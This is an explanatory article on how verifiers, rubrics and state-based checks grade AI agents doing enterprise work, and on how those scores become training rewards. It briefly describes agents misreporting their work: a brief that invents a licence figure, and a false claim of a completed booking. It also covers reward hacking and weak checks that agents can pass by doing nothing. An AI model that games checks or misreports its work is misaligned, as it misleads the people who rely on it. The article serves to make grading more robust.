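# Grading and Rewarding AI Agents on Open-Ended Enterprise Work Without a Reference Answer

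## Agent work that has no answer key

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task by calling tools such as search, databases, email and file editors. Companies give agents work that office staff used to do, such as preparing a brief on a customer, resolving a support case or updating sales records. Someone then has to judge whether the work is good, usually without a reference answer, meaning a stored correct answer to compare it with. Two competent employees would write different briefs on the same customer, and their manager might accept either.

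A verifier is whatever judges the work. It can be a program (a program check), a second AI model (a model judge) or a person. It applies criteria, which are single statements about the work that it can mark true or false, or grade. Companies use the scores to choose between agents and to decide which work to send out. Developers also turn scores into a reward, the number a model is trained to increase, so a grading mistake can affect how the next model behaves.

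### An invented example: the customer brief

In an invented example, a sales manager at a software company is about to meet a large customer and asks an agent to write a brief, save it in a given folder and update the next-step field of the customer's record in the customer database. The agent looks up the customer, opens a table of licence data, reads some recent emails, writes two pages, saves the file, fills in the field and reports that it has finished.

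The rows in the licence table show 156 of the customer's 200 licences in use, which is 78%. The figure in the brief is 92%.

Even if the rest of the brief is excellent, a manager who believes the 92% figure will go into the meeting thinking the customer has almost run out of licences, and may try to sell more when 44 are unused.

### How a run unfolds and what it leaves behind

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to delivery. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes a run with six elements: the task, the model, the harness, the workspace, the outcome and the verification. The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the text the model reads, carries out the tool calls the model proposes, and feeds back the results. The workspace is everything the agent can read or change, such as files, applications and business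 records.

The run is a loop. The harness gives the model the instruction and a record of the run so far. The model proposes an action, such as a query for the customer's licence data. The harness executes the query and adds the returned rows to the record, which the model reads before proposing its next action. This continues until the model delivers its result or reaches a step limit. Because the harness determines what the model can see and do, a score measures the model and harness together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, states explicitly.

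After the run, a grader can examine the trace, the delivered file and the records the agent changed, including any it should not have changed. The trace is the full record of the run, with all messages, tool calls, and their inputs and results. In the example, the grader could use it to check whether the agent ever opened the licence table, and so whether the agent misread the rows or made up the 92%.

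The trace may not match the state of the records. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a successful booking, when the test of success is whether the reservation exists in the database. Xu and colleagues make a finer distinction, between four steps: the agent attempts an action, the interface accepts the call, the change takes effect in the target record, and someone or something checks the change against the requirement. Each step can happen without the next. For example, the customer database may acknowledge the update to the next-step field and still hold the old text.

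The last thing to inspect is what happens after the brief is delivered, including how the meeting goes and whether the customer renews some months later. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a recap of an expert workshop at the Brookings Institution, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can assess agents' capabilities apart from such downstream consequences. These consequences are also the hardest evidence to use, because a renewal has many causes and the brief is at most a small one.

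*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what this work looks like in practice. It is a test built from the real use of an agent at an AI startup with more than 100 employees. Staff messaged the agent in private or group chats, uploaded files, and expected both a correct reply and usable files, such as spreadsheets, slides, PDFs and web pages. The researchers recovered 5,291 candidate tasks from the archive and kept 852 after checking, among other things, that the input files still existed and that each task made sense on its own.

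### Where an answer or a test settles the matter

Much of the recent progress in AI reasoning came from tasks with answers that can be checked automatically. When DeepSeek trained the models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it had them put the final answer to a maths problem in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a program could check it. For competition programming, a compiler ran the model's code on a fixed set of test cases. The model could reason in any way, because the final answer or the test results determined whether it was correct. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

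A customer brief has no single correct answer to check against. One good brief might open with the renewal date and another with an unresolved support complaint. A verifier that compares both with a single stored brief marks one of them down for being different. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* points out that reference answers have this weakness for open-ended text in general. The standard also depends on what the work is for. Anthropic notes that a market scan, due diligence for an acquisition and a scientific report each need a different idea of "comprehensive", and that experts may disagree about whether a synthesis meets it.

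Much of the requirement also goes unstated. The manager did not write that usage figures must match the licence table, or that the agent should leave the rest of the customer record alone, though any colleague would know both. The agent can find some of the missing information as it works. Xu and colleagues use the term "work openness" for how far it must discover the relevant files, rules and permissions during the run. Some of the missing information is known only to the manager.

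One response is to remove the ambiguity from the tasks. Anthropic advises test writers to aim for tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and to make everything the grader checks clear from the task description. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. The team wrote each task so that only one final state of the database was possible, which let a program compare the final database with a stored goal state. If the instructions left out a preferred payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose differently from run to run and change the result. The team therefore rewrote the tasks repeatedly and ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for remaining ambiguity.

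This trade-off is sensible for refunds and rebookings, but it works only when a task can be written to have one correct outcome. Real managers do not write instructions that way, so a test without any ambiguity is a little easier than the job.

Some parts of the brief do have an answer key, even though the brief as a whole does not. Licence usage has exactly one right value, which a program with access to the right data can compute. Even code, which can be tested, may pass every test and still be hard to maintain. The brief lacks a single check that covers everything the manager cares about. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges the same limit, noting that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing and that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on.

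### Evaluation, runtime checking and reward

People use the word "grading" for three activities with different purposes.

A team evaluates an agent by running it on many tasks to measure how good it is, check whether the new version beats the old one, or decide whether to deploy it. Anthropic distinguishes automated tests before launch, which are repeatable and don't affect real customers, from monitoring in production, which captures real behaviour but usually has no known right result to grade against.

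Runtime checking decides whether a particular action or piece of work goes ahead. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), another survey, places the check inside the agent's loop, where a verifier validates each action the model proposes before the tool runs. Read-only queries can pass with little scrutiny, while payments and other irreversible steps need extra evidence or a person's confirmation. In the example, a runtime check could hold back the brief until someone had explained the 92%.

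Reward is the use of scores in training, where the number changes the model itself.

The same verifier can be used to compare agents, check work at runtime and train models, but its mistakes have different consequences in each case. A verifier that errs at random can still rank two agents correctly over several hundred tasks. At runtime, the manager has one brief for one meeting, so accuracy on average doesn't help if that brief is misjudged. In training, if the verifier repeats a mistake in the same circumstances, the model learns it. The available evidence also differs, because a test designer can prepare a hidden goal state in advance, but nobody has prepared one for a live request.

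### How training uses a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced one widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for maths problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents.

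GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. Each run gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of this run − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the agent writes the customer brief four times, and the verifier gives one run a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful run has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training then makes the successful run's actions more likely and the others' less likely. Other terms in the formula limit how much one update can change the model and penalise drift from an earlier version.

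*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use the procedure on whole agent runs as well as single answers. Training applies only to the text the model wrote and skips the results the tools returned. The difficulty is that the reward comes at the end, after perhaps dozens of steps. In the basic form, every step of a run gets the same advantage, so training encourages or discourages a careful reading of the customer's emails together with the wrong licence figure.

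If all runs in a group receive the same reward, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that task, as *RePO* (2025) points out. GRPO also has no measure of quality apart from the reward. If the verifier doesn't check the licence table, and a brief with 92% in it reads more persuasively than the others, that run scores above its group's average and training makes similar runs more likely. Raising the reward without doing the work the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

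### False passes, false fails and repeated runs

A verifier can be wrong in two directions. A false pass accepts bad work, and a false fail rejects good work. (Papers usually write "false positive" and "false negative".)

The customer brief with its 92% would be a false pass if it got through. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their own design allows one, since an agent could skip the customer confirmation that the shop's rules require before a return and still leave the database in exactly the right state. False fails tend to come from overly literal checks. *ThinkingBox-Bench*, a test built from enterprise support tasks, also compares the final records with a stored goal state, and *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) notes that a correct decision fails there if the agent records it with nonstandard field values. Anthropic mentions a grader that penalised 96.12 because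 the expected answer was 96.124991…. Loosening such a check lets through more good work, but usually some bad work too.

Agents also vary from run to run on the same task, so one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits work where someone can pick out a good attempt and discard the rest, but not customer support, where each case gets only one attempt.

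In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of its runs has a 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, chance of succeeding on all three of three runs, a measure called pass^3. This assumes the agent has the same 75% success rate on every task. An agent that always succeeds on three tasks out of four and always fails on the fourth also averages 75%, but its pass^3 is 75%. The second agent is easier to use, since a company can learn which task not to give it.

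Grading errors also affect this number. If a verifier wrongly failed one good run in twenty, at random, a flawless agent would have a pass^3 of only about 86%.

### What a grader could ask about the brief

For the invented run, the list of reasonable questions is already long:

- Is there a file in the given folder, and does it open?
- Does the next-step field hold a sensible next step, and does it agree with the brief?
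- Would the manager find the brief useful for this particular meeting?
- Did the agent look at the right customer, and did it read the licence table before writing about licences?
- Did it follow company policy, for instance on which customer data may go into a shared document?
- Does each factual claim match its source? (The 92% does not.)
- Did the agent change anything that nobody asked it to change, such as another field or an old file?
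- How much did the run cost, including the time the manager spent checking it?
- What happened at the meeting, and later with the contract?
- If the agent did the task ten more times, how often would the result be acceptable?

A program can answer the first of these questions in a fraction of a second. The one about usefulness needs judgement, and the one about the contract may have no clear answer for a year. The run with the wrong figure could do well on nearly all of them. The answers don't determine whether that one error should fail the whole run or only take off a few points. Somebody has to decide that and write down the rule before a verifier can apply it.

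## Writing criteria that can be checked

A rubric is the list of criteria for a task, usually with weights. The sales manager who asks for a customer brief doesn't supply one. Whoever writes the rubric has to work out what the manager needs, turn that into statements a verifier can judge, and make sure the verifier judges them correctly.

### From a request to a list of obligations

The first step is to restate the request and the reason for it. Surge AI, a company that sells expert-written data for training AI models, has its rubric authors read several model responses to a task, then write down in their own words what the user wants and why. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) calls this rule "intent over literalism". It gives the example of a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish.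 A rubric based only on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary.

For the brief, the restatement might be: "The manager will use this to decide what to propose at the meeting, so needs to know how much of the product the customer uses and what the customer is unhappy about." A long history of the customer's company would then receive no credit.

Sometimes only the manager knows the answer. *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) trains an agent to ask the manager a few questions before the work starts and to write a weighted rubric from the answers. Training penalises the agent for asking too much or making the rubric too complex. Here, asking whether the manager plans to offer more licences would resolve much of the uncertainty. However, a language model supplied the answers in ARCANE's first training dialogues, and a busy manager may be less forthcoming.

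The next step is to list the requirements the work must meet. The request states some of them, such as the updated next-step field, and leaves others unstated, such as figures that match their sources. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had annotators write down both kinds. For instance, a request for a walking tour for the elderly implies rest breaks and accessible routes.

Rubric writers disagree about whether to look at finished work before writing criteria. RubricBench hid all responses from its annotators so that they would not bend the criteria to fit those responses. Surge AI's rubric writers read responses first. In *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a system from Huawei, AI models draft the obligations from the task alone and then revise them after seeing a few runs. That order seems best, since the first draft is independent of the work and the revision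 can cover mistakes nobody foresaw.

### Separating requirements from matters of degree

Reward Engine scores obligations that are either met or not, such as stating the correct licence figure, as pass or fail. It scores matters of degree, such as how well the brief prepares the manager for the meeting, as fail, partial or full, with a written description of each level. It instructs the drafting models to treat something as a requirement only if the task itself supports it, and to keep professional recommendations in the three-level group. Without these instructions, a model that favours bullet points could make them a condition of passing.

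Each criterion needs to be worded so that a verifier can check it against something observable. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) tests agents that turn web designs into working pages. It contrasts "Did the agent demonstrate good planning?" with "Did the agent create a token file before writing components?" A token file collects the design's colours, fonts and spacing in one place. Two judges can easily disagree about whether planning was good, but they can check the trace to see when the agent created the file.

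Surge AI also tells its authors to put the correct answer in a factual criterion, so that the judge compares the work with it instead of relying on memory. For example, "The brief states that 156 of 200 licences, or 78%, are in use" is better than "The brief states licence usage correctly", which leaves the judge to find the correct figure. This works when somebody has looked up the answer beforehand. For a live request, the criterion has to specify where the answer is and how to compute it.

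### Testing a criterion on good, bad and borderline work

A model judge can misapply a criterion that seems clear to its author. At Surge AI, the author grades a reference response by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict. The author then edits the response so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. This procedure exposed a problem with a criterion requiring a poem to "avoid alliteration", because the judge counted the words "his heart" as a violation. The author fixed the criterion by specifying poetic alliteration, the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds.

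For the brief, the author would take a good version and change only the 78% to 92%. If the judge still passes the brief, it may be checking only that a percentage is present.

Borderline cases make the author decide what the criterion means. A first draft of a rubric for the brief, with test cases, could look like this:

| Criterion | Good work | Bad work | Borderline work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence usage equals licences in use divided by licences held, from the customer's rows in the licence table, to the nearest percentage point (requirement) | "78%" | "92%" | "156 of 200", with no percentage: pass |
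| The next-step field names an action that the brief also recommends (requirement) | Both propose a training session | The field still holds the old text | The field reads "follow up": fail |
| The brief mentions every support case open when the agent wrote it (requirement) | Both open cases appear | One is missing | Both appear, but the brief calls one of them resolved: fail |
| The first paragraph prepares the manager for the meeting (matter of degree) | Full: it names the main issue and recommends a position | Fail: it describes the company's history | Partial: it names the issue but recommends nothing |

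Two of the borderline cases show that the draft isn't finished. The first criterion should allow an equivalent count, and the third should require the brief to give each case's status.

### How finely to split a criterion

Mehta and colleagues aim for criteria that each test the smallest *meaningful* unit. They warn that literally following the usual advice, to test one thing per criterion, makes the scores worse.

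Suppose an author splits the licence criterion into four: the brief mentions licence usage, gives it as a percentage, states how many licences the customer holds, and gives the right percentage. A brief that wrongly reports "92% of 200 licences" passes the first three. A brief that states that the agent could not open the licence table passes only the first. If the criteria count equally, the wrong brief scores three times as high as the honest one, and training on those scores would encourage the agent to make up figures. With a single criterion for the correct usage figure, the wrong brief would get no credit.

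Criteria can also be too broad. If the only criterion is that the brief be "accurate and useful", a brief with one wrong date fails just like one that is wrong throughout, and the verdict doesn't show what to fix. A workable test of a criterion is whether the manager would care if it alone failed. The manager would care about a wrong usage figure, but not about a missing percent sign.

Researchers have not agreed on how many criteria a rubric should have. Surge AI's rubrics have 10 to 40 per task, and Mehta and colleagues argue that this detail helps training, because a response that meets 28 of 30 criteria scores well above one that meets 15. They report that training on their rubrics improved a small model, but they did not isolate which of their design rules mattered. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, want the fewest criteria that suffice, since each one adds cost, review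 time and another chance for the verifier to err. They also drop criteria that any current model would pass.

### Experts and models as authors

LH-Bench compared two rubrics for the same 92 runs. A language model had written the first, with eight graded criteria, and experts had written the second, with four. Three AI models from different companies scored every run under both. Gupta and Chandwani measured how far the judges agreed using Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

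κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two judges who each pass half of all runs at random will agree on about 50% of them. If two judges with those same pass rates agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. LH-Bench uses scores from 1 to 5, so it uses a version of κ that weights each disagreement by the square of its size.

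Average agreement between judges (κ) was 0.46 with the model-written rubric and 0.60 with the expert-written one. Nearly all of the gain came from Gemini agreeing more with the other two judges. Agreement between Claude and GPT was nearly the same with both rubrics (0.63 and 0.64).

Expertise may not have caused the improvement, because the experts' rubric was also shorter and described observable events, while the model's used labels such as "Inadequate" and "Expert". Judges can also agree with one another and still be wrong. On individual runs, their scores barely agreed with a human expert's ratings (κ of 0.08 at best).

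Some evidence suggests that a criterion's wording matters whoever wrote it. In *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), AI models wrote all the criteria. Judges' agreement with a reference judge averaged a κ of 0.72 on criteria that contained the knowledge needed for grading, and 0.61 on criteria that left the judge to supply it. Only 59 of the 5,386 judgments used the second kind of criterion, so the difference is uncertain.

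*RubricBench* is a more direct comparison of authors. It has 1,147 pairs of responses to requests in chat, coding, science and safety, and for each pair a record of which response people preferred. An AI judge has to pick the preferred one with no rubric, with a rubric it writes itself, or with a human-written rubric. DeepSeek-v3.2 was right 38.8% of the time with no rubric, 57.8% with its own and 84.9% with the human one, a gap of about 27 points between the two rubrics. Across seven judge models the gap ranged from 22 to 28 points. (A judge can score below 50% because the researchers favoured pairs in which the worse response looks better, for example by being much longer.)

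More compute did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4. It reached 64.5% with just two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric.

Depending on the method, the generated rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of what they contained matched no human criterion. In one case, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the rate, but the generated one checks the arithmetic, so a response that assumed 3% scored higher than one that asked. Under a rubric like that, an agent that guesses a licence figure would also score higher than one that reports it could not find the table.

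The gap for enterprise work could be quite different, because the pairs are hard by design and none involves an agent working with company records. The result is still a good reason not to let a model write a rubric unsupervised.

### The case for generated rubrics

The main argument against expert-written rubrics is their cost. Tkachenko and colleagues accept that these rubrics are the best available, but note that some datasets needed hundreds of physicians or bankers to write them. At Surge AI, one expert drafts the rubric, a second reviews it and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. A company is unlikely to do that for every brief its sales staff request.

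Rubric generation can also include a systematic search for gaps in the rubric. Rubricon drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's responses from a weak model's. It then has a model write deliberately bad responses whose flaws the rubric might miss. A separate reviewer lists the flaws, and each one the rubric doesn't cover becomes a new criterion. Finally, the system removes criteria that evasive responses can satisfy and those that the weak model passes clearly more often than the strong one.

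The team ranked eight models' responses to each task under the generated rubric and again under the experts' rubric. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.428, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The next-best method reached 0.393. On RubricBench, Rubricon picked the preferred response 59.8% of the time, counting only pairs whose scores clearly differed. These figures are modest, but GPT-5.1 wrote the criteria, and newer models may do better.

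Experts can write flawed criteria too. Tkachenko and colleagues left out the chemistry section of one benchmark because its criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision.

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend a sensible compromise in which models draft rubrics and experts edit them. Another is to show the model expert rubrics for similar tasks before it writes a new one, as Dhole and Agichtein (2026) do in *RubricRAG*. This brought the generated rubrics closer to human ones than showing the model a few fixed examples did. A company could pay experts to write rubrics for its most common types of brief and use those to generate the rest.

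### Vague tasks produce vague rubrics

Even a good rubric writer can't write precise criteria for a vague task. *QUBRIC*, a paper from Amazon and Georgia Tech, gives the example of "explain machine learning", which has too many good answers for any rubric to cover. The writer ends up with criteria like "clear and accurate", which judges apply inconsistently.

Having a model make a task more specific can make it useless for training. One original question was about what testosterone level is safe in men. A simple rewrite changed this to the upper limit "according to the Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline", and the criteria then required a particular number attributed to that guideline. All four sampled responses failed all six criteria, so the task would provide no training signal under GRPO.

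QUBRIC's own method collects key points from several strong models' answers, then builds a scenario around one or two of those points. In this case, the question became what a sports medicine consultant should do about an athlete with a reading of 1,450 ng/dL. Ten of the thirteen new criteria separated better responses from worse ones.

Developers of a training set can rewrite their tasks in this way, but a company handling a live request can't, because the manager wants an answer to the original question. The company can ask the manager for the missing details or accept that part of the rubric will stay vague.

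### Reward Engine: testing the checks before using them

Reward Engine automates most of the steps above for agents that work with files and tools. Its running example is a weekly report with the same error as the customer brief. The report has a completion rate of 92%, but the rate calculated from the source rows is 78%. Reward Engine works in four stages.

1. **Draft.** Three AI models list the obligations, first from the task alone and then after seeing three initial runs. Another model turns each obligation into a check. This is either code, such as a calculation of the rate from the source rows, or a model's judgment of evidence it has first located. Every check returns a verdict with a receipt, such as "expected 78%, observed 92%: fail". The receipt distinguishes a broken requirement from missing evidence and from a check that crashed.
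2. **Attack.** The system creates cases to catch its own checks out. Control cases should pass, error cases contain a specific violation, and boundary cases are near misses. Other models label each case without seeing the checks or the reason for the attack.
3. **Repair.** When a check disagrees with a label, the system proposes a fix. It accepts the fix only if at least one failure disappears, every case that previously matched its label still does, and no case is left without a verdict.
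4. **Freeze.** The checks then stay fixed while the agent improves its work. Any defects found during use wait for the next round, so an apparent improvement can't come from a change in the standard.

For example, suppose the completion-rate check accepts only the exact text "78%" and wrongly fails a report with "78.0%". Accepting anything within 15 points would fix that error, but the system rejects this repair because it would also pass the report with 92%, which the original check correctly failed. The system could accept a repair that compares the two numbers after rounding.

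During use, a model reviews the agent's work with up to three of the checks at a time, and the agent can revise twice. The system also makes one attempt without the checks and another guided by separate advice. Models then rank the three attempts. The attempt without the checks is the default, and another replaces it only if it ranks higher and fails no test that the default passes.

Feng and colleagues evaluated this on two benchmarks that have their own graders. WorkBuddy Bench Office has 50 tasks involving spreadsheets, PDFs and other documents. They also used 104 task versions from Claw-Eval, which provides simulated services for agents to work in.

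The researchers first compared pairs of attempts at the same task. In 82.3% of pairs on WorkBuddy and 80.5% on Claw-Eval, the frozen checks did not reverse the benchmark grader's order, with ties counted as not reversing it. The system may have seen some of the attempts while building its checks, so agreement on new work could be lower.

Pass³, or success on all three runs, rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on WorkBuddy and from 78.4% to 83.7% on Claw-Eval. The evidence for these gains is weak because the 95% confidence interval starts at zero on WorkBuddy and extends below zero on Claw-Eval. Always delivering the revised attempt did better, at 56.0% and 87.5%, with both intervals above zero. The checks therefore seem more useful for telling the agent what to fix than for choosing between attempts, at least where consistency matters most. The three runs were successive rounds that shared information,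 so these figures aren't comparable with pass³ from independent runs.

The system makes many more model calls than a single run of the agent, and Feng and colleagues did not compare it with other ways of using the same number of calls, such as running the agent more times and having a model pick the best attempt. They also did not train a model on the checks, so nobody knows how reliable the checks would be as a reward.

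The labels are another weak point, because they come from AI models whose accuracy the team did not measure. The repair rule preserves agreement with a label whether the label is right or wrong. It also can't add an obligation that nobody thought of. If no drafting model includes the obligation to leave the rest of the customer record unchanged, and no later attack reveals it, an agent that overwrites another field can pass every check.

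## Checking the files and records the agent leaves behind

A program can open the saved brief, read the customer's record and compare both with the company's data. It needs no reference answer if something else determines the right value, such as the licence table, another file from the same run, or a copy of the database from before the agent started.

### Opening the file and recomputing the figure

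The simplest checks confirm that the given folder contains a file, that the file opens and contains text, and that the next-step field isn't empty. The brief with the 92% passes all of these because none of them examines the figure. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, has a similar case, a task that asked for a workbook with washer images cropped from five documents, without any marketing text. The agent embedded five images, enough to pass a check on their number, but two of them still showed part of a promotional badge or banner.

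To catch the 92%, a program has to work out the figure again:

1. Select the customer's rows in the licence table, as the table stood during the run.
2. Count the licences the customer holds (200) and the ones in use (156).
3. Divide: 156 ÷ 200 = 0.78, or 78%.
4. Find the usage figure in the brief (92%).
5. Compare the two after rounding. They differ by 14 percentage points, so the brief fails.

This kind of check is most likely to go wrong in steps 1 and 4. If the program counts expired licences, it gets a different total and fails a correct brief. If it takes the first percentage on the page, it may pick up a discount instead of the right figure. Asking the agent to list its key figures in a small table makes step 4 easier, but the program then has to confirm that the table matches the text.

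*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second AI model inspects the agent's results with tools and improves its checking procedure between rounds. In one example, a budget workbook needs the right payers, consistent expense totals and revenue after tax. The initial checks looked for expected labels and column headers, so a workbook with wrong totals could pass. The updated procedure reads the cells, so the totals can be recomputed. On 97 simulated banking support tasks, the full system's chosen results passed 49.5% of the time, compared with 46.0% without inspection and 35.1% for a single attempt. The experiment was repeated only three times, so the 3.5-point gain from inspection is suggestive at best.

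### Consistency between files

Some checks need no outside data. *DUET* (2026) lists several for spreadsheets: totals add up, a year's figure equals the sum of its months, recalculating the percentages gives the same results, shares of a whole all use the same total, and no cell shows an error value. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on financial spreadsheets, requires a value to match everywhere it appears, so net income must be the same in the income statement and the cash flow statement. For the customer brief, a program could compare the usage figure in the text with the one in an attached slide.

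If the agent copied 92% into both, they agree and the check passes, even if the figure is wrong. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports this weakness in automatically extracted checks for work that spans several desktop applications. Those checks mostly tested whether the results were consistent with one another, so the researchers used fixed correct values in the final checks. For the brief, the licence table can supply that value.

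### Comparing the records before and after

A program can also copy the database before and after the run and list the differences. In the example, the list should contain one changed field in one customer's record. Any other difference is a possible side effect. This check doesn't require an ideal wording for the next step.

*SAGE* (Khoury, Lin and Mishra, 2026) derives checks of this kind from a workflow's rules, without a stored sequence of correct actions. In one example, a user asks to book in Oxford, but the agent fluently confirms Cambridge and never records the number of people. SAGE compares the record before and after each turn and looks for four faults: a value the user gave that the agent didn't record, a recorded value that nothing in the conversation supports, a question about the wrong field, and a confirmation that comes too early. Fixed rules and small local models settled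 81–91% of the criteria and left the rest undecided. SAGE scored higher than the best GPT-4.1 judge on three of four test sets and tied on the fourth, but only one of the three differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The test also favoured SAGE because the researchers had planted the same four faults it looks for.

When the conversation and the database disagree, *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance system that generates checks, relies on the database wherever it can, because the agent's own account may be false. In one banking task, the agent had to verify the customer's identity and log the verification. The researchers deleted the logging call from a correct run. A check written without this preference for the database still passed the run, because the customer had mentioned a date of birth. The Veritas check failed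 the run because the log entry was missing.

### Grading by final state: τ-bench and its successors

τ-bench, the customer service test described earlier, compares the final database with a stored goal state. The test writer lists the correct changes, and a program makes them on a fresh copy of the database to produce that goal. Yao and colleagues then compute the reward as

reward = (final database matches the goal) × (messages contain the required information)

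Each factor is 0 or 1, so an agent that makes the right refund but leaves out an amount the customer asked for scores 0. The order of the agent's lookups doesn't affect the score. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that a score this simple ignores efficiency and the quality of the conversation.

In June 2025, Sierra, the company behind the test, released τ²-bench, in which the agent must also guide the customer through a shared task. τ³-bench followed in March 2026 with voice calls and a banking domain. Sierra's *τ-voice* reuses 278 of the text tasks and the same grading program, so voice and text scores are directly comparable. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) covers banking and gives the agent 698 company documents to search, but grading still depends on the final database.

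The older tasks are now too easy to separate the best models. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, even a small open model (Qwen3.5-4B) scores 100%. OpenRouter, which passes requests to model providers, uses the airline tasks to compare those providers, because scores are high enough that differences between models matter less. The banking tasks are harder. When they were released, Sierra reported about 25% for the best model, GPT-5.2, and only 40% when the model received exactly the documents it needed. Qwen3.8 Max leads an undated Artificial Analysis leaderboard with 51.3%.

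The newest benchmark in the family, τ^τ-bench (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), requires an agent to *build* a customer service agent from a company's records and conversations with a simulated client. The finished agent then serves simulated customers and is graded in the usual way. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code, passed 23.9% of these conversations, while a reference version written by experts passed 82.2%.

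A stored goal state can be a poor test. Zhang and colleagues audited 146 airline and banking tasks by making small changes to each task's correct run. Some changes were harmless, such as an extra lookup, and others made the run wrong, such as a missing step or a slightly different value. They also tried a run that did nothing.

- On 89 tasks, the official grader judged every case correctly.
- On 33 tasks, it rejected the empty run but passed at least one of the wrong ones. On average it caught only 53% of a task's wrong runs.
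- On 24 airline tasks, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, as when the agent should refuse a request. Doing nothing therefore passes the comparison, and on 23 of these tasks it earns full marks.

The grader never rejected a harmless variation, so all the errors in this audit were false passes.

### StateForge: partial credit for the right changes

A reward of 0 or 1 doesn't distinguish an agent that made nine of ten changes from one that made none. Rewarding the agent for making the same tool calls as a stored example penalises any other route to the same result. *StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from the Beijing Institute of Technology, Huawei and Peking University, instead rewards the changes the agent makes.

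They first build a simulated application with its own records. A program then carries out a sequence of tool calls, and the difference between the starting and final records becomes the target. An AI model writes a task description from that target. A further audit confirms that the task asks for every change in the target, or that the change necessarily follows from the request. Any sequence of calls that produces the target gets full marks:

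reward = required changes made correctly ÷ (required changes + unexpected changes)

Suppose a task requires two changes, and the agent makes one of them and adds an unrelated record with two fields. Each field counts as an unexpected change, so the score is one correct change divided by the sum of two required and two unexpected changes, or 1/4. Without the extra record, it would be 1/2. If the agent should update Alice's address but updates Bob's instead, the score is zero, even if every tool call succeeds. This score makes up 90% of the final reward, and the other 10% is for correctly formatted actions.

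The team produced 544 simulated applications and 1,697 tasks, with an average of 69 tool calls per task. They trained Qwen3.5-4B first on examples of successful runs and then with GRPO on the reward. The table gives the model's scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | Before training | After examples | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, average of three domains | 84.40 | 85.33 | 91.17 |
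| DeepPlanning Shopping, fully correct carts | 35.83 | 42.50 | 43.33 |
| BFCL-v3, tool use over several turns | 25.25 | 27.00 | 27.25 |

Reward training added almost six points on τ²-bench and less than one on the other benchmarks. Fei and colleagues did not train a comparison model to match stored tool calls, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from rewarding the changes the agent made.

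The method also assumes one correct outcome per task. Fei and colleagues leave tasks with several acceptable outcomes to future work. For the customer brief, a similar reward could cover where the agent saved the file and which field it updated, but not the text of the brief, which has no single correct version.

### Scale AI's test of 603 generated checks

Companies that need thousands of checks will have AI models write them. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, a study published by the data company Scale AI in September, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used coding models to write 603 verifier programs for office tasks. Every verifier gave its task's reference answer a perfect score of 1.0.

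The researchers then took 38 tasks, from fields such as finance, law and engineering, and corrupted the most important number in each finished document. None of the 38 verifiers failed its document, and 25 gave it a score of 1.0. The other 13 detected the error in one of their criteria, but because the score was an average over all the criteria, it fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

The 25 cases in which the verifier gives 1.0 need a new or better criterion. In the other 13, the right criterion exists but carries too little weight. If 25 criteria are weighted equally, for example, a document that fails one still scores 96%. Shi and colleagues recommend a hard gate for headline figures, so that a wrong one fails the whole document.

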